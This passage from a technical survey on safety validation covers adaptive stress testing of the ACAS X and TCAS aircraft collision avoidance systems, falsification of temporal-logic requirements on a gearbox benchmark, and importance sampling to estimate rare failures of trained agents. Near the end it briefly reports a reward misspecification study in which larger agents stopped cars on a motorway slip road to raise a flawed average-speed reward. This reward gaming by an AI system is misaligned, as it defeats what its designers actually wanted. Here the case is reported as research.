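The paper emphasises that TCAS had 39% more failing paths than ACAS X. The number of starting states is probably a better measure, since paths from the same search may be close variants. That measure favours ACAS X more strongly. Neither count gives the probability of failure, for which the paper cites the Lincoln Laboratory simulations. In those, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

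The individual failures showed the drawback of ACAS X alerting later than TCAS. Later alerting helped to cut the number of alerts by about half in one set of encounters, but it leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X issued its pilot an advisory to level off, but too late, while TCAS had advised both pilots earlier. In another, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised them to level off, but they passed through the same height before they could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its original advice, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely.

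Delays also caused problems for TCAS. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed in height, so following them brought the aircraft closer again. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded. Following the reversed advisories led to a third crossing and a near collision. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

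Lee and colleagues judged that all the failures unique to ACAS X were rare in operation, and reported them to the developers. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, and in September 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted it as the successor to TCAS.

### Simulation and proof on the same prototype

The tests with two and three aircraft used version 13 of ACAS X, the version whose table Jeannin and colleagues had checked, so the two approaches can be compared directly. The simulator ran the complete software, and intruders could turn and change their climb rate. It also applied later advisories, which removed the main source of false alarms in the proof-based study. That study could not have found the circular disagreement, because its model had only one intruder.

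The simulator was more realistic in only some ways. Its sensors had no noise, though the software had to estimate some of the intruder's motion. Its pilots all complied with advisories in the same way after the same delay, whereas the proofs covered every compliant vertical manoeuvre.

The main difference is that a grid point that passed was safe under the proof's assumptions, while the 82 searches that found no failure don't guarantee safety even for their own starting states.

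### Settling on one kind of failure

A search for the most likely failure returns one path, which may be a poor guide to the overall danger. Suppose a system can fail in one way through a single path with probability one in a million, and in another way through 1,000 paths, each with probability one in ten million. The search should return the single path, but the second kind of failure is 100 times as likely in total.

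Delecki and colleagues call this the drawback of falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing. Lee and colleagues found varied failures by searching from many starting states, but each search still concentrated on its own best path.

Later methods try to sample the whole range of failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the shape of the distribution to move from one sample to the next. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators, to produce failing paths. In tests on a toy problem, a balancing pendulum, and a simulated lunar lander, the diffusion model captured the different kinds of failure better than adaptive stress testing but took longer to run.

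In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA Ames started from the policy learned by adaptive stress testing, which gives a harmful disturbance for every state, not just those on the best path. They then run the simulator many times, sometimes drawing an ordinary random disturbance and otherwise one near the policy's choice. The random variation takes the runs into other states, where the policy may lead to different failures. The same samples can also be used to estimate the failure probability.

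On ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, the learned policy caused a failure 97% of the time. A failure here is a near collision, which means coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The 97% rate measures how well the policy causes failures, not how often drones would fail in normal use.

### Later uses

Adaptive stress testing has spread beyond collision avoidance. Moss adapted it for programs that give a result only at the end of a run, and used it to look for errors in the flight-path predictions of a commercial flight management system under development. Katz and colleagues also list driving systems and language models among its uses. The textbook by Kochenderfer and colleagues came out in November 2026. A 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a conference for users of the Julia programming language, demonstrated some of the book's algorithms on aircraft collision avoidance.

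Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (November 2026) applied the approach to a ship's collision avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their simulator joins separate programs for the hull, engine, rudder and other parts. These programs may come from different companies, and their internal workings may be hidden. They used a neural network with memory instead of labelling hidden states with lists of seeds. The network can infer some of the hidden state from earlier observations.

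The network controls two other ships. An earlier version of the method controlled one ship and produced only near-collisions. To keep the ships' behaviour realistic, the network steers them only by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each ship, one at a time, and every waypoint must take the ship onwards. After training on 100 traffic situations, the network caused a collision in 68 of them. A network without memory, trained by the same method, caused collisions in 58.

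This reward scores how likely a path is using an assumed bell curve of course changes, so paths with gradual changes count as more likely. Another term rewards the ships for heading towards a point where they can intercept the vessel under test. The resulting collisions involve smooth courses, which are not necessarily common at sea. To find the most likely collisions, a developer would need a model of real ship traffic, comparable to the radar-based model of air traffic that the aircraft researchers had.

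## Engine and gearbox controllers: search guided by distance from failure

Adaptive stress testing ranked safe encounters by how close the aircraft came to each other, which was easy because a near mid-air collision is defined by distance. Rules for engines and gearboxes often combine several quantities with time limits, so it is less obvious how close a run came to breaking one. Researchers have a general method for turning such rules into scores and have tested it for years on a small model of a car with an automatic gearbox.

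### The gearbox benchmark

The model began as a demonstration by MathWorks, which makes the simulation software Simulink. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) proposed it as a standard test. Its two inputs are the throttle and the brake, from which the simulator calculates the car's speed, the engine's speed and the gear. The same inputs always give the same result. The controller changes gear when the car's speed has stayed past a threshold for a set time.

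The model has only 69 blocks, but Hoxha and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could prove it met their requirements. Its equations are non-linear and use lookup tables, and the thresholds for changing gear depend on the inputs as well as the car's state. Since the model runs quickly, researchers use it for falsification, the search for one trace that violates a requirement.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, uses ten requirements for this model, including:

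- **AT1:** the car stays below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds.
- **AT51 to AT54:** after changing into first, second, third or fourth gear, the car stays in that gear for at least 2.5 seconds.
- **AT6a:** if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below 35 mph for the first 4 seconds. AT6b is similar, with a limit of 50 mph for 8 seconds.

These requirements are test problems more than real design rules. A car that passes 120 mph at full throttle isn't faulty, and changing a requirement's limits makes it easier or harder to break.

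### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) adapts linear temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and adds time limits to "always" and "eventually". In STL, AT1 is

G₀₋₂₀ (speed < 120)

where the small numbers give the time window in seconds. Robustness is a number that measures how far a trace is from violating the formula. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. The calculation starts with the simple comparisons and works outwards.

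| Part of the formula | Its robustness |
|---|---|
| speed < 120 | 120 − speed |
| speed > 100 | speed − 100 |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the smallest value of A in the time window |
| eventually A | the largest value of A in the time window |

"And" takes the smaller of its parts' values because the whole statement fails if either part fails. "Always" works like an "and" across all moments, and "eventually" works like an "or" across them. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it needs no rule of its own.

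Here is a short invented trace, with one reading every five seconds:

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 0 | 55 | 88 | 108 | 117 |
| 120 − speed | 120 | 65 | 32 | 12 | 3 |
| speed − 100 | −100 | −45 | −12 | 8 | 17 |

The robustness of AT1 is 3, the smallest number in the third row. The robustness of "eventually faster than 100 mph" is 17, the largest number in the last row. A rule that required both would score 3. If the last speed were 121 mph, AT1 would score −1, and the trace would be a counterexample. A trace that peaks at 60 mph would score 60 on AT1.

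Readings five seconds apart could miss a brief burst of speed between them. The competition's simulators record a reading every hundredth of a second.

### The falsification loop

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two long-established toolkits for Simulink models, both search by repeating the same few steps:

1. Describe the input signal with a few numbers. A throttle can move in infinitely many ways, so the tool sets its position only at certain times, called control points, and fills in the rest by a fixed rule.
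2. Run the simulator with that input.
3. Calculate the robustness of the resulting trace.
4. If it is below zero, stop and report the input.
5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose new numbers, and repeat until a violation appears or the budget runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through AT1 with seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 mph at 20 seconds, and the robustness is 0.42. It passes 120 mph shortly afterwards, outside the time window. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 mph within the window, and the robustness is −0.21.

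Flooring the pedal breaks AT1 by only 0.2 mph, so very few combinations of the ten numbers break it. In the 2026 competition, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. By the 3/N rule, after 15,000 clean runs, probably no more than 0.02% of random inputs break AT1. That estimate may well be correct, but random inputs hardly ever hold the throttle fully open for 20 seconds, which a driver could easily do.

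### How the search chooses its next input

Search methods differ mainly in how they carry out the last step of the loop and what they need from the simulator to do it.

| Method | How it chooses the next input | What it needs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Makes a random change to the current input, keeps every improvement, and occasionally keeps a worse input | One score per run |
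| Cross-entropy method | Tries a batch of random inputs, keeps the lowest-scoring few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those | One score per run, usually for many runs, though a batch can run in parallel |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, and tries an input where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain | One score per run, with similar inputs mostly getting similar scores |
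| Reinforcement learning | Learns to choose the next stretch of input from what has happened so far in the run | Readings during the run, and a way to set the input step by step |

Simulated annealing keeps some worse inputs so that it can escape a local minimum. The usual version keeps an input that raises the score by D with probability e^(−D/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If D is 5, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 10 but under 1% at a temperature of 1.

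Bayesian optimisation does more calculation between runs to reduce the number of runs needed, which helps when simulations are slow. Reinforcement learning can get feedback before a run is over. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool in the 2026 competition, pauses after each stretch of input to calculate how much the car's current behaviour is contributing to a violation, and uses the result as the reward.

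Some simulations take hours, and at one hour per run, a budget of 1,500 runs would take two months. ARIsTEO, another competitor, therefore learns a fast imitation of the simulator from a few runs and searches that instead. It then replays any violation on the original simulator and refines the imitation if necessary, as in the replay-and-refine procedure for abstractions. FReaK also learns an imitation, but one that follows linear equations, so a solver can calculate, without trial and error, which input should have the lowest robustness. This is somewhat like having white-box access, but only to FReaK's own approximation of the system.

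### Where the score misleads

**Plateaus.** The gear rules give a search little guidance because a gear is a whole number. If a tool writes "in fourth gear" as "gear > 3.5", the robustness of that part is 0.5 whenever the car is in fourth. A car that nearly breaks AT54 by leaving fourth gear after 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one that stays in it for 20 seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that the score stuck at fixed levels like this, and their tool failed to break AT51 or AT54 in any of its ten attempts. Other definitions of robustness measure how close an event came to its deadline, so they would give these two cars different scores.

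Hoxha and colleagues also point out that the car changes gear only some time after the speed and throttle change, which makes it hard to tell which earlier input caused the shift.

**Local minima.** A search can reach an input that scores better than all its neighbours but breaks nothing. To break AT6a, the car must pass 35 mph within 4 seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for all 30. The robustness is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's top speed in the first 4 seconds. Suppose the driver holds the throttle steady, with these invented results:

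| Throttle | Peak engine speed (rpm) | Top speed in 4 seconds (mph) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2,000 | 20 | 15 |
| Medium | 2,990 | 34 | 1 |
| Slightly heavier | 3,100 | 36 | 100 |

A search that only raises or lowers the whole throttle signal will stop at the medium setting. Pressing harder at the start and easing off early might break the rule, but a search would have to change the signal's shape to find this, and some of the shapes in between may score worse.

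Researchers can't be certain that a search is stuck in a local minimum. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 attempts without improvement as a sign that it is. Its experiments used formulas for which simulated annealing found violations in 55% to 90% of runs. The other 10% to 45% of runs found none, even though violations existed.

**The scale problem.** Robustness compares numbers with different units as if they were alike. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a rule that the car must be going faster than 20 whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm. At any moment the robustness is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20, and a violation needs both to be negative. Consider three possible moments:

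| Engine (rpm) | Car speed | 4,000 − rpm | speed − 20 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 21 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 3,100 | 90 | 900 | 70 | 900 |

In the second row the car is almost slow enough for a violation, but the score is the same as in the first. The third row has the best score, even though the car would have to slow down by 70. The search gets almost no information about the car's speed until the engine is close to 4,000 rpm. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the first margin 60 times as large and the problem worse.

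When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller margin, even if the other condition is proportionally closer to its limit. Suppose the engine must stay below 4,500 rpm and the car below 120 mph. At 4,400 rpm and 60 mph, the margins are 100 and 60, so the robustness is 60. The score depends only on the car's speed, which is half its limit, although the engine is about 2% below its own.

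Dividing each quantity by its range would make the two comparable, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the range in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead avoid comparing the two numbers. Their program treats the two halves of the rule like two slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, it picks one half and searches for inputs that lower that half's robustness. It usually picks the half that has produced the higher reward so far, but occasionally tries the other. The reward is the improvement relative to earlier scores, so a fall from 1,000 to 900 counts the same as a fall from 10 to 9. "Or" rules need extra care because both halves must fail at the same moment.

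In experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on how well this method worked. It also did better than Breach on benchmarks from earlier papers, where the scale problem had little effect.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026, ARCH-COMP's falsification category had eight tools and 30 requirements for systems that included the gearbox, a fuel controller, a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-avoidance system. Each tool made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for inputs whose shape the participants chose and for inputs in a fixed format. For some of the fixed-format results, the table shows how many of the ten attempts succeeded, with the median number of simulations they took in brackets. AFC27 requires the fuel controller to keep the mixture of air and fuel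 close to its target from one to five seconds after a sharp change in throttle.

| Tool | Method | AT1 | AT54 | AT6b | AFC27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | No guidance | 0 | 10 (42) | 10 (588) | 0 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with a partly hand-made score | 0 | 10 (127) | 9 (180) | 9 (109) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,226) | 10 (23) | 6 (538) | 10 (101) |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 (24) | 10 (24) | 10 (64) | no result |
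| ForeSee | Scores one part of the rule at a time | 8 (381) | 10 (27.5) | 10 (245.5) | 10 (2) |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 (1) | 10 (87) | 9 (160) | 10 (1) |

The medians leave out failed attempts, so they make tools that often failed look better than they were. Ψ-TaLiRo also had a harder task, because its limit of 1,500 simulations covered all ten gearbox requirements together. None of the tools used the cross-entropy method, but ForeSee used a related one called CMA-ES, which also shifts a distribution towards better inputs.

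Random sampling broke nine of the ten gearbox requirements in every attempt, so all but AT1 are poor tests of whether a tool can find rare failures. ATheNA failed on AT1 even though its designers had given it a score that favoured high throttle and low braking.

On AT6b, which combines engine speed with car speed, four of the guided tools succeeded less often than random sampling. ATheNA and GLLMPro each failed once in ten attempts, Ψ-TaLiRo four times and ARIsTEO six. These results are consistent with the scale problem but do not prove that it was the cause. ForeSee, which some of the same researchers designed to avoid the problem, succeeded every time and needed fewer than half as many simulations as random sampling. However, when participants could choose the shape of the inputs, random sampling was slightly faster than ForeSee.

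Khandait and colleagues declared no winner. FReaK, the strongest tool of the previous year, did not take part. In 2025 it had broken AT1 in all ten fixed-format attempts, with a median of three simulations, and AT6b with a median of 11.

### Language models as searchers

GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 with the rule, the signal names and the earlier scores to suggest up to eight inputs at a time. GLLMPro broke AT1 with its first simulation in every attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much the names help in their own tool, using a smaller model. When the prompt contained only numbered inputs and scores, the model took 25.2 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one of ten attempts. Adding the rule and words such as "throttle" and "brake" cut the average to 1.4 simulations, with no failed attempts.

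With a stronger model, the tool came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements in a comparison with the 2025 competitors. It did much worse where the names gave no useful hint. For example, on a requirement for a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, it found a violation in only one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 simulations. Random sampling found one in every attempt, after an average of 39 simulations.

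Knowledge of the signals does not explain all the successes. Random sampling failed to break another rule for the same magnet, but the language model broke it on the first try even when the prompt contained neither the names nor the rule, so any simple first guess would probably have worked. The gearbox model has also been public for over a decade, so language models may have seen it in training, and comparing prompts cannot separate memory from reasoning.

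Each search step for the gearbox took 82 seconds on average with the stronger model. That is reasonable when a simulation takes an hour, but not when simulations run as quickly as they do here.

### Requirements that still defeat the tools

The pressure in a steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of the run. No tool reported violating this requirement in 2026, but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists FReaK as having found a violation in all ten attempts, with a median of 29 simulations.

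No tool that tried to break SB2 in either year found a violation. SB2 is a rule for an artificially generated system. It requires that at every moment in the first 18 seconds, an output either is above 90 or falls below 50 within six seconds. The searches cannot show whether the system always satisfies this rule or violations are just hard to find.

One program, Part-X, is designed to provide information even when a search finds no failure. It divides the possible inputs into regions, fits a statistical model to the scores in each, and estimates what share of all inputs break the rule, with 95% confidence bounds. These bounds are unreliable if the fitted model is wrong, as it was in the competition for the second-gear rule, AT52, with fixed-format inputs. Both bounds were zero, but Part-X itself broke the rule in all ten attempts, and random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to break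 it, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs do.

### The work left for people

Someone has to write each requirement as an STL formula. "After changing into first gear" refers to two successive moments, but time in STL is continuous and has no next moment, so the competition's rules define "next" as some time between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds later. Companies also rarely publish their real requirements. For *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues had to rewrite rules from Volvo Cars for the gearbox model because the originals were confidential.

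Falsification can help with this step. In requirement mining, a program proposes a rule, searches for violations, and loosens the rule until it finds none. Engineers can then compare the final rule with what they intended. Requirement mining exposed a bug in a prototype controller for the airflow in a diesel engine.

People also choose the range and shape of the inputs, and this choice can matter more than the search method. When participants chose the shape, random sampling broke AT51 in only one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. In the fixed format, where the throttle and brake can jump to a new value every five seconds, it broke AT51 every time, with a median of 16 simulations. The fixed format had the opposite effect on AT52, raising the median from 2 simulations to 65. The rules also allow full throttle and full brake at the same time, so an engineer has to decide whether a failure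 under such driving matters.

Some tools require people to guide the search itself. ATheNA's designers studied each model and wrote a separate score for each requirement. Their score for AT51 does not use robustness. It steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%, with the brake as high as possible. This nearly gives ATheNA the answer, yet the tool succeeded in only five of ten attempts when participants chose the input shape.

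Someone must also build the simulator and check the violations it produces. The competition's organisers rerun the submitted inputs where they can, and some violations disappear. FalCAuN, a tool that learns a state diagram and model-checks it, samples the signals only at intervals, so it reported some violations that the full traces did not confirm. The checker also rejected some valid inputs because the exported file had rounded a throttle angle just under 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which was forbidden. The gearbox model has perfect sensors, so no search will find a failure caused by sensor noise until someone adds noise to the model.

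## A simulated humanoid and racing car: learning where failures lie

A search of the gearbox model could measure how close each run came to breaking the speed rule, so a car reaching 119 mph counted as closer than one reaching 60. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind in London could measure only whether each run had failed, and the agents they tested hardly ever did. They made up for this by using records from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more common.

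### Two well-trained agents

One agent controls a simulated humanoid and has to keep it standing. Each run, or episode, starts from one of about 60 million standing poses and lasts up to 1,000 steps. The agent fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres. The other agent drives a car alone round a simulated racetrack and fails if it hits a wall. Twelve numbers define the shape of each track.

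The tester chooses the starting pose or the track but cannot control the randomness in the agent and simulator after that. The same pose may lead to a fall in one episode and not in the next, so each starting condition x has its own failure probability, f(x).

The researchers tested five agents of each type. The median humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes and failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the detection formula given earlier, even 300,000 random test episodes would have a 6.5% chance of showing no failure. With 10,000 episodes, the chance would be 91%.

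The simulator tracks the height of the humanoid's head, so the researchers could probably have used it to score how close the humanoid came to failure. They used only the yes-or-no result, which is all a tester has when there is no good score of this kind. They argue that the cross-entropy method would not work here because it would need far more than 300,000 episodes of the final agent to collect enough failures to learn from.

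### Learning from weaker versions

The training program had already recorded how each episode started and whether it ended in failure. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a second neural network, the failure predictor. It estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore. The researchers left out the start of training, when the agents failed very often, and used the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car.

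The humanoid's predictor looks up the 32 most similar poses in the records and averages their outcomes, giving closer matches more weight. If even the closest matches are poor, the estimate moves towards 50%. Unfamiliar poses therefore count as risky, and the search tends to test them.

The search for a failure then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 10,000 ordinary starting poses at random, or 1,000 tracks for the car.
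2. Use the predictor to estimate the risk of each.
3. Run the final agent from the riskiest one, and stop if it fails.

The first two steps take little compute because they don't require running the agent. Drawing a new batch each time also protects against a predictor that is badly wrong about one pose.

| Finding a first failure | Humanoid | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing: median episodes (range) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
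| With the predictor: median episodes (range) | 33 (19 to 56) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Random testing: time | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| With the predictor: time | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Training the predictor: time | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |

With the predictor's training included, the search was 61 times as fast as random testing for the humanoid and 27 times as fast for the car. These speedups are much smaller than the 3,100-fold and 198-fold reductions in episodes. But the tester has to train the predictor only once, and episodes matter more than computing time when each one requires running a physical machine.

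A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One of the five agents survived all of these starting poses but still failed from others. The method did not work for the car, because the agents had trained on deliberately harder tracks and fewer than 20 of the training tracks could also occur in the test. The predictor did better because it could generalise from old failures to new starting conditions.

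### Correcting for a biased search

The search picked dangerous poses on purpose, so finding a fall in 33 episodes does not mean the humanoid falls once in every 33. With importance sampling, the tester still runs risky conditions more often than they would normally occur, but corrects for this by giving each failure there less weight.

Let P(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use. The overall failure probability is

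p = Σ P(x) f(x)

where Σ means "add up over every x". The tester draws conditions from a different distribution, Q(x), called the proposal. A safe episode counts as 0, and a failure counts as the weight P(x)/Q(x). For example, if the proposal makes a pose ten times as common as usual, each failure from that pose counts as one tenth. The estimate is the average over all episodes, and its expected value is

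Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p

The estimate is therefore correct on average as long as the proposal gives every condition in which the agent can fail some chance of being selected. A poor proposal still gives estimates that vary widely from one test to the next.

For a single episode, the variance is the mean of the squared result minus p². Since a result is either 0 or the weight, the mean square is

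Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)]² × f(x) = Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)

The best proposal makes this sum as small as possible. Giving condition x a slightly larger share of the episodes reduces the sum at a rate of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)². If this rate were higher for one condition than for another, the tester could improve the proposal by moving episodes from the second to the first. At the best proposal, then, the rate is the same for every condition. Taking square roots gives

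Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x)

Suppose the humanoid starts upright nine times in ten and leaning one time in ten. From an upright start it fails once in 10,000 episodes, and from a leaning start once in 100. The overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109. The table compares three ways of dividing the test episodes. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for a standard error of 10%.

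| Weighting of each start | Share upright | Share leaning | What an upright failure counts for | What a leaning failure counts for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 92,000 |
| By √f | 47% | 53% | 1.9 | 0.19 | 30,000 |
| By f | 8% | 92% | 10.9 | 0.109 | 92,000 |

Weighting by the failure probability itself is no better than plain sampling here. It picks upright starts so rarely that a failure from one appears only about once in 121,000 episodes, and then counts for 10.9. The estimate is therefore usually a little low and occasionally much too high. This weighting has no advantage over plain sampling whenever every starting condition has some chance of failure, because f(x) then cancels out of the sum and leaves a mean square of p, the same as for plain sampling.

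The square root is needed because the tester does not control what happens after the start. If the tester could fix all the randomness, each episode would either always fail or never fail, so f would be 0 or 1 and taking its square root would change nothing. The best proposal would then draw only failing episodes, in proportion to how often they normally occur. Delecki and colleagues, who control the disturbances throughout a run, try to approximate this distribution.

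### Savings in estimating risk

The true f is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues used their predictor's estimates. Their program draws an ordinary starting condition, keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted risk, and otherwise draws again. Doubling every prediction would leave the proposal unchanged, so only the relative risks need to be accurate. This matters because the predictor was trained on weaker agents, and so tends to overestimate how often the final agent fails.

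The researchers counted the episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. For the humanoid, this took 15,000 episodes with importance sampling and 510,000 with plain sampling, a 34-fold reduction. For the car, it took 750 and 11,000 episodes, a 14-fold reduction. The reductions are smaller than in the search for a first failure because a good estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, whereas the search needs only one example.

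More precise estimates require far more runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) estimates that plain sampling needs about 100/p runs for a 10% error, where p is the failure probability. That would be 11 million episodes for the median humanoid agent.

Better estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so plain sampling gave no way to choose among them. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using plain sampling.

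In these tests, the search could vary only the starting condition. Delecki and colleagues note that earlier importance-sampling methods usually handle only a few such inputs. Their own method chooses a disturbance at every step based on the system's current state. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can become extremely large or small. If the proposal makes each disturbance in a 100-step run just 1.1 times as likely as usual, a failure in that run has a weight of only about 1/13,800. Unless the proposal is very well designed, the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbances.

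### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same way?

The predictor is useful only if weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. In the ideal case, training makes every starting condition safer by the same factor. The riskiest starting conditions then remain the riskiest, so failures from early in training show where to look for failures in the final version.

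The method can go badly wrong if a new kind of failure appears late in training. Suppose the humanoid learns a quicker way to regain its balance, and this makes it fall from a pose that used to be safe. The records contain many safe episodes from similar poses and few or no falls, so the predictor rates the pose as safe and the search avoids it. The estimated failure probability will usually be too low, but if the agent does fall from that pose, the failure gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

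One safeguard, used by Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, is to draw some of the conditions from ordinary use. If half of the episodes start in ordinary conditions, Q(x) is always at least half of P(x), so no weight can exceed 2. This limits how far the estimate can jump, but the tester will find the new failure only about half as often as with plain sampling. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain and guided sampling side by side, which takes at most twice as much testing as plain sampling alone.

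Their results support the assumption for these two tasks. To find the true failure probabilities, they ran 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. The guided estimates matched these probabilities closely enough to rule out a predictor that missed most failures. An estimate within a factor of three of the true value could still miss a kind of failure that accounted for half the total, although importance sampling also did better at stricter tolerances.

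Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version of the humanoid agent was often not the safest. The researchers therefore searched for failures in the version of each agent that their method rated most reliable. The training records continued to the end of training, so the predictor may have learned partly from versions later than the one it was helping to test. Someone testing a newly finished agent would not have records from later versions.

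In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) tested the assumption on ten successive versions of an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding a pursuer. For each version, a search program learned how to move the pursuer to catch the agent. Reusing what it had learned from earlier versions cut the number of training steps by up to half. The initial advantage from reuse shrank for later versions, probably because they were harder to catch. Adjusting only the last layer of the previous search network usually gave a worse final result than starting from scratch. A method that combined all the earlier networks with a newly trained one did better.

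In a second experiment, a simulated car's blind spot narrowed from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. Reuse cut the training steps more than tenfold in some cases. But this experiment favours reuse, because narrowing a blind spot is unlikely to create new kinds of failure.

More capable agents can fail in ways that weaker ones do not. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed reward functions. In four cases, behaviour changed suddenly as the agents became larger. In one simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road so that the main traffic never had to slow down. A predictor trained on the small networks would have had no examples of this,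 but the behaviour was not rare in the larger networks, so a few ordinary runs would have revealed it.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found a similar shift between generations of language models on security tasks. Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before it had observed the state of the system it was working on, while Gemini 3.7 usually got past that point and often failed later.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compared two learned robot policies, each directed by the same language-model agent. The policies failed in the same 164 of 510 test episodes, close to the 168 expected if their failures were independent within each task. They therefore did poorly on the same tasks, but one policy's failure in a particular scene did not predict the other's. Either the policies have different weaknesses or chance decides many of the outcomes, and one episode per scene is too few to tell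 which.

### Testing robots without their training history

An outside evaluator often receives only the finished agent, without its earlier versions or training records, and needs another source of information about failures.

The evaluator can cause failures deliberately. *SafeFall* (2025) identified six causes of falls in experiments with a real humanoid robot, including sensor drift, slipping feet and delayed control. It reproduced these in simulation, one to three per run, and generated 81,920 trajectories for training a fall predictor and a program that reduces the damage from falls. A predictor trained this way may still miss falls with other causes.

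*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) instead trains an anomaly detector on the policy's own runs in ordinary conditions, then uses it to predict how well the policy will perform in unusual conditions without running the robot in them. It also avoids building an accurate simulator for a camera-guided policy, which can take months. Where a simulator exists, the search can vary the objects as well as the scene. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) made small changes to the shapes of objects and found severe failures in policies for grasping, inserting parts and opening drawers.

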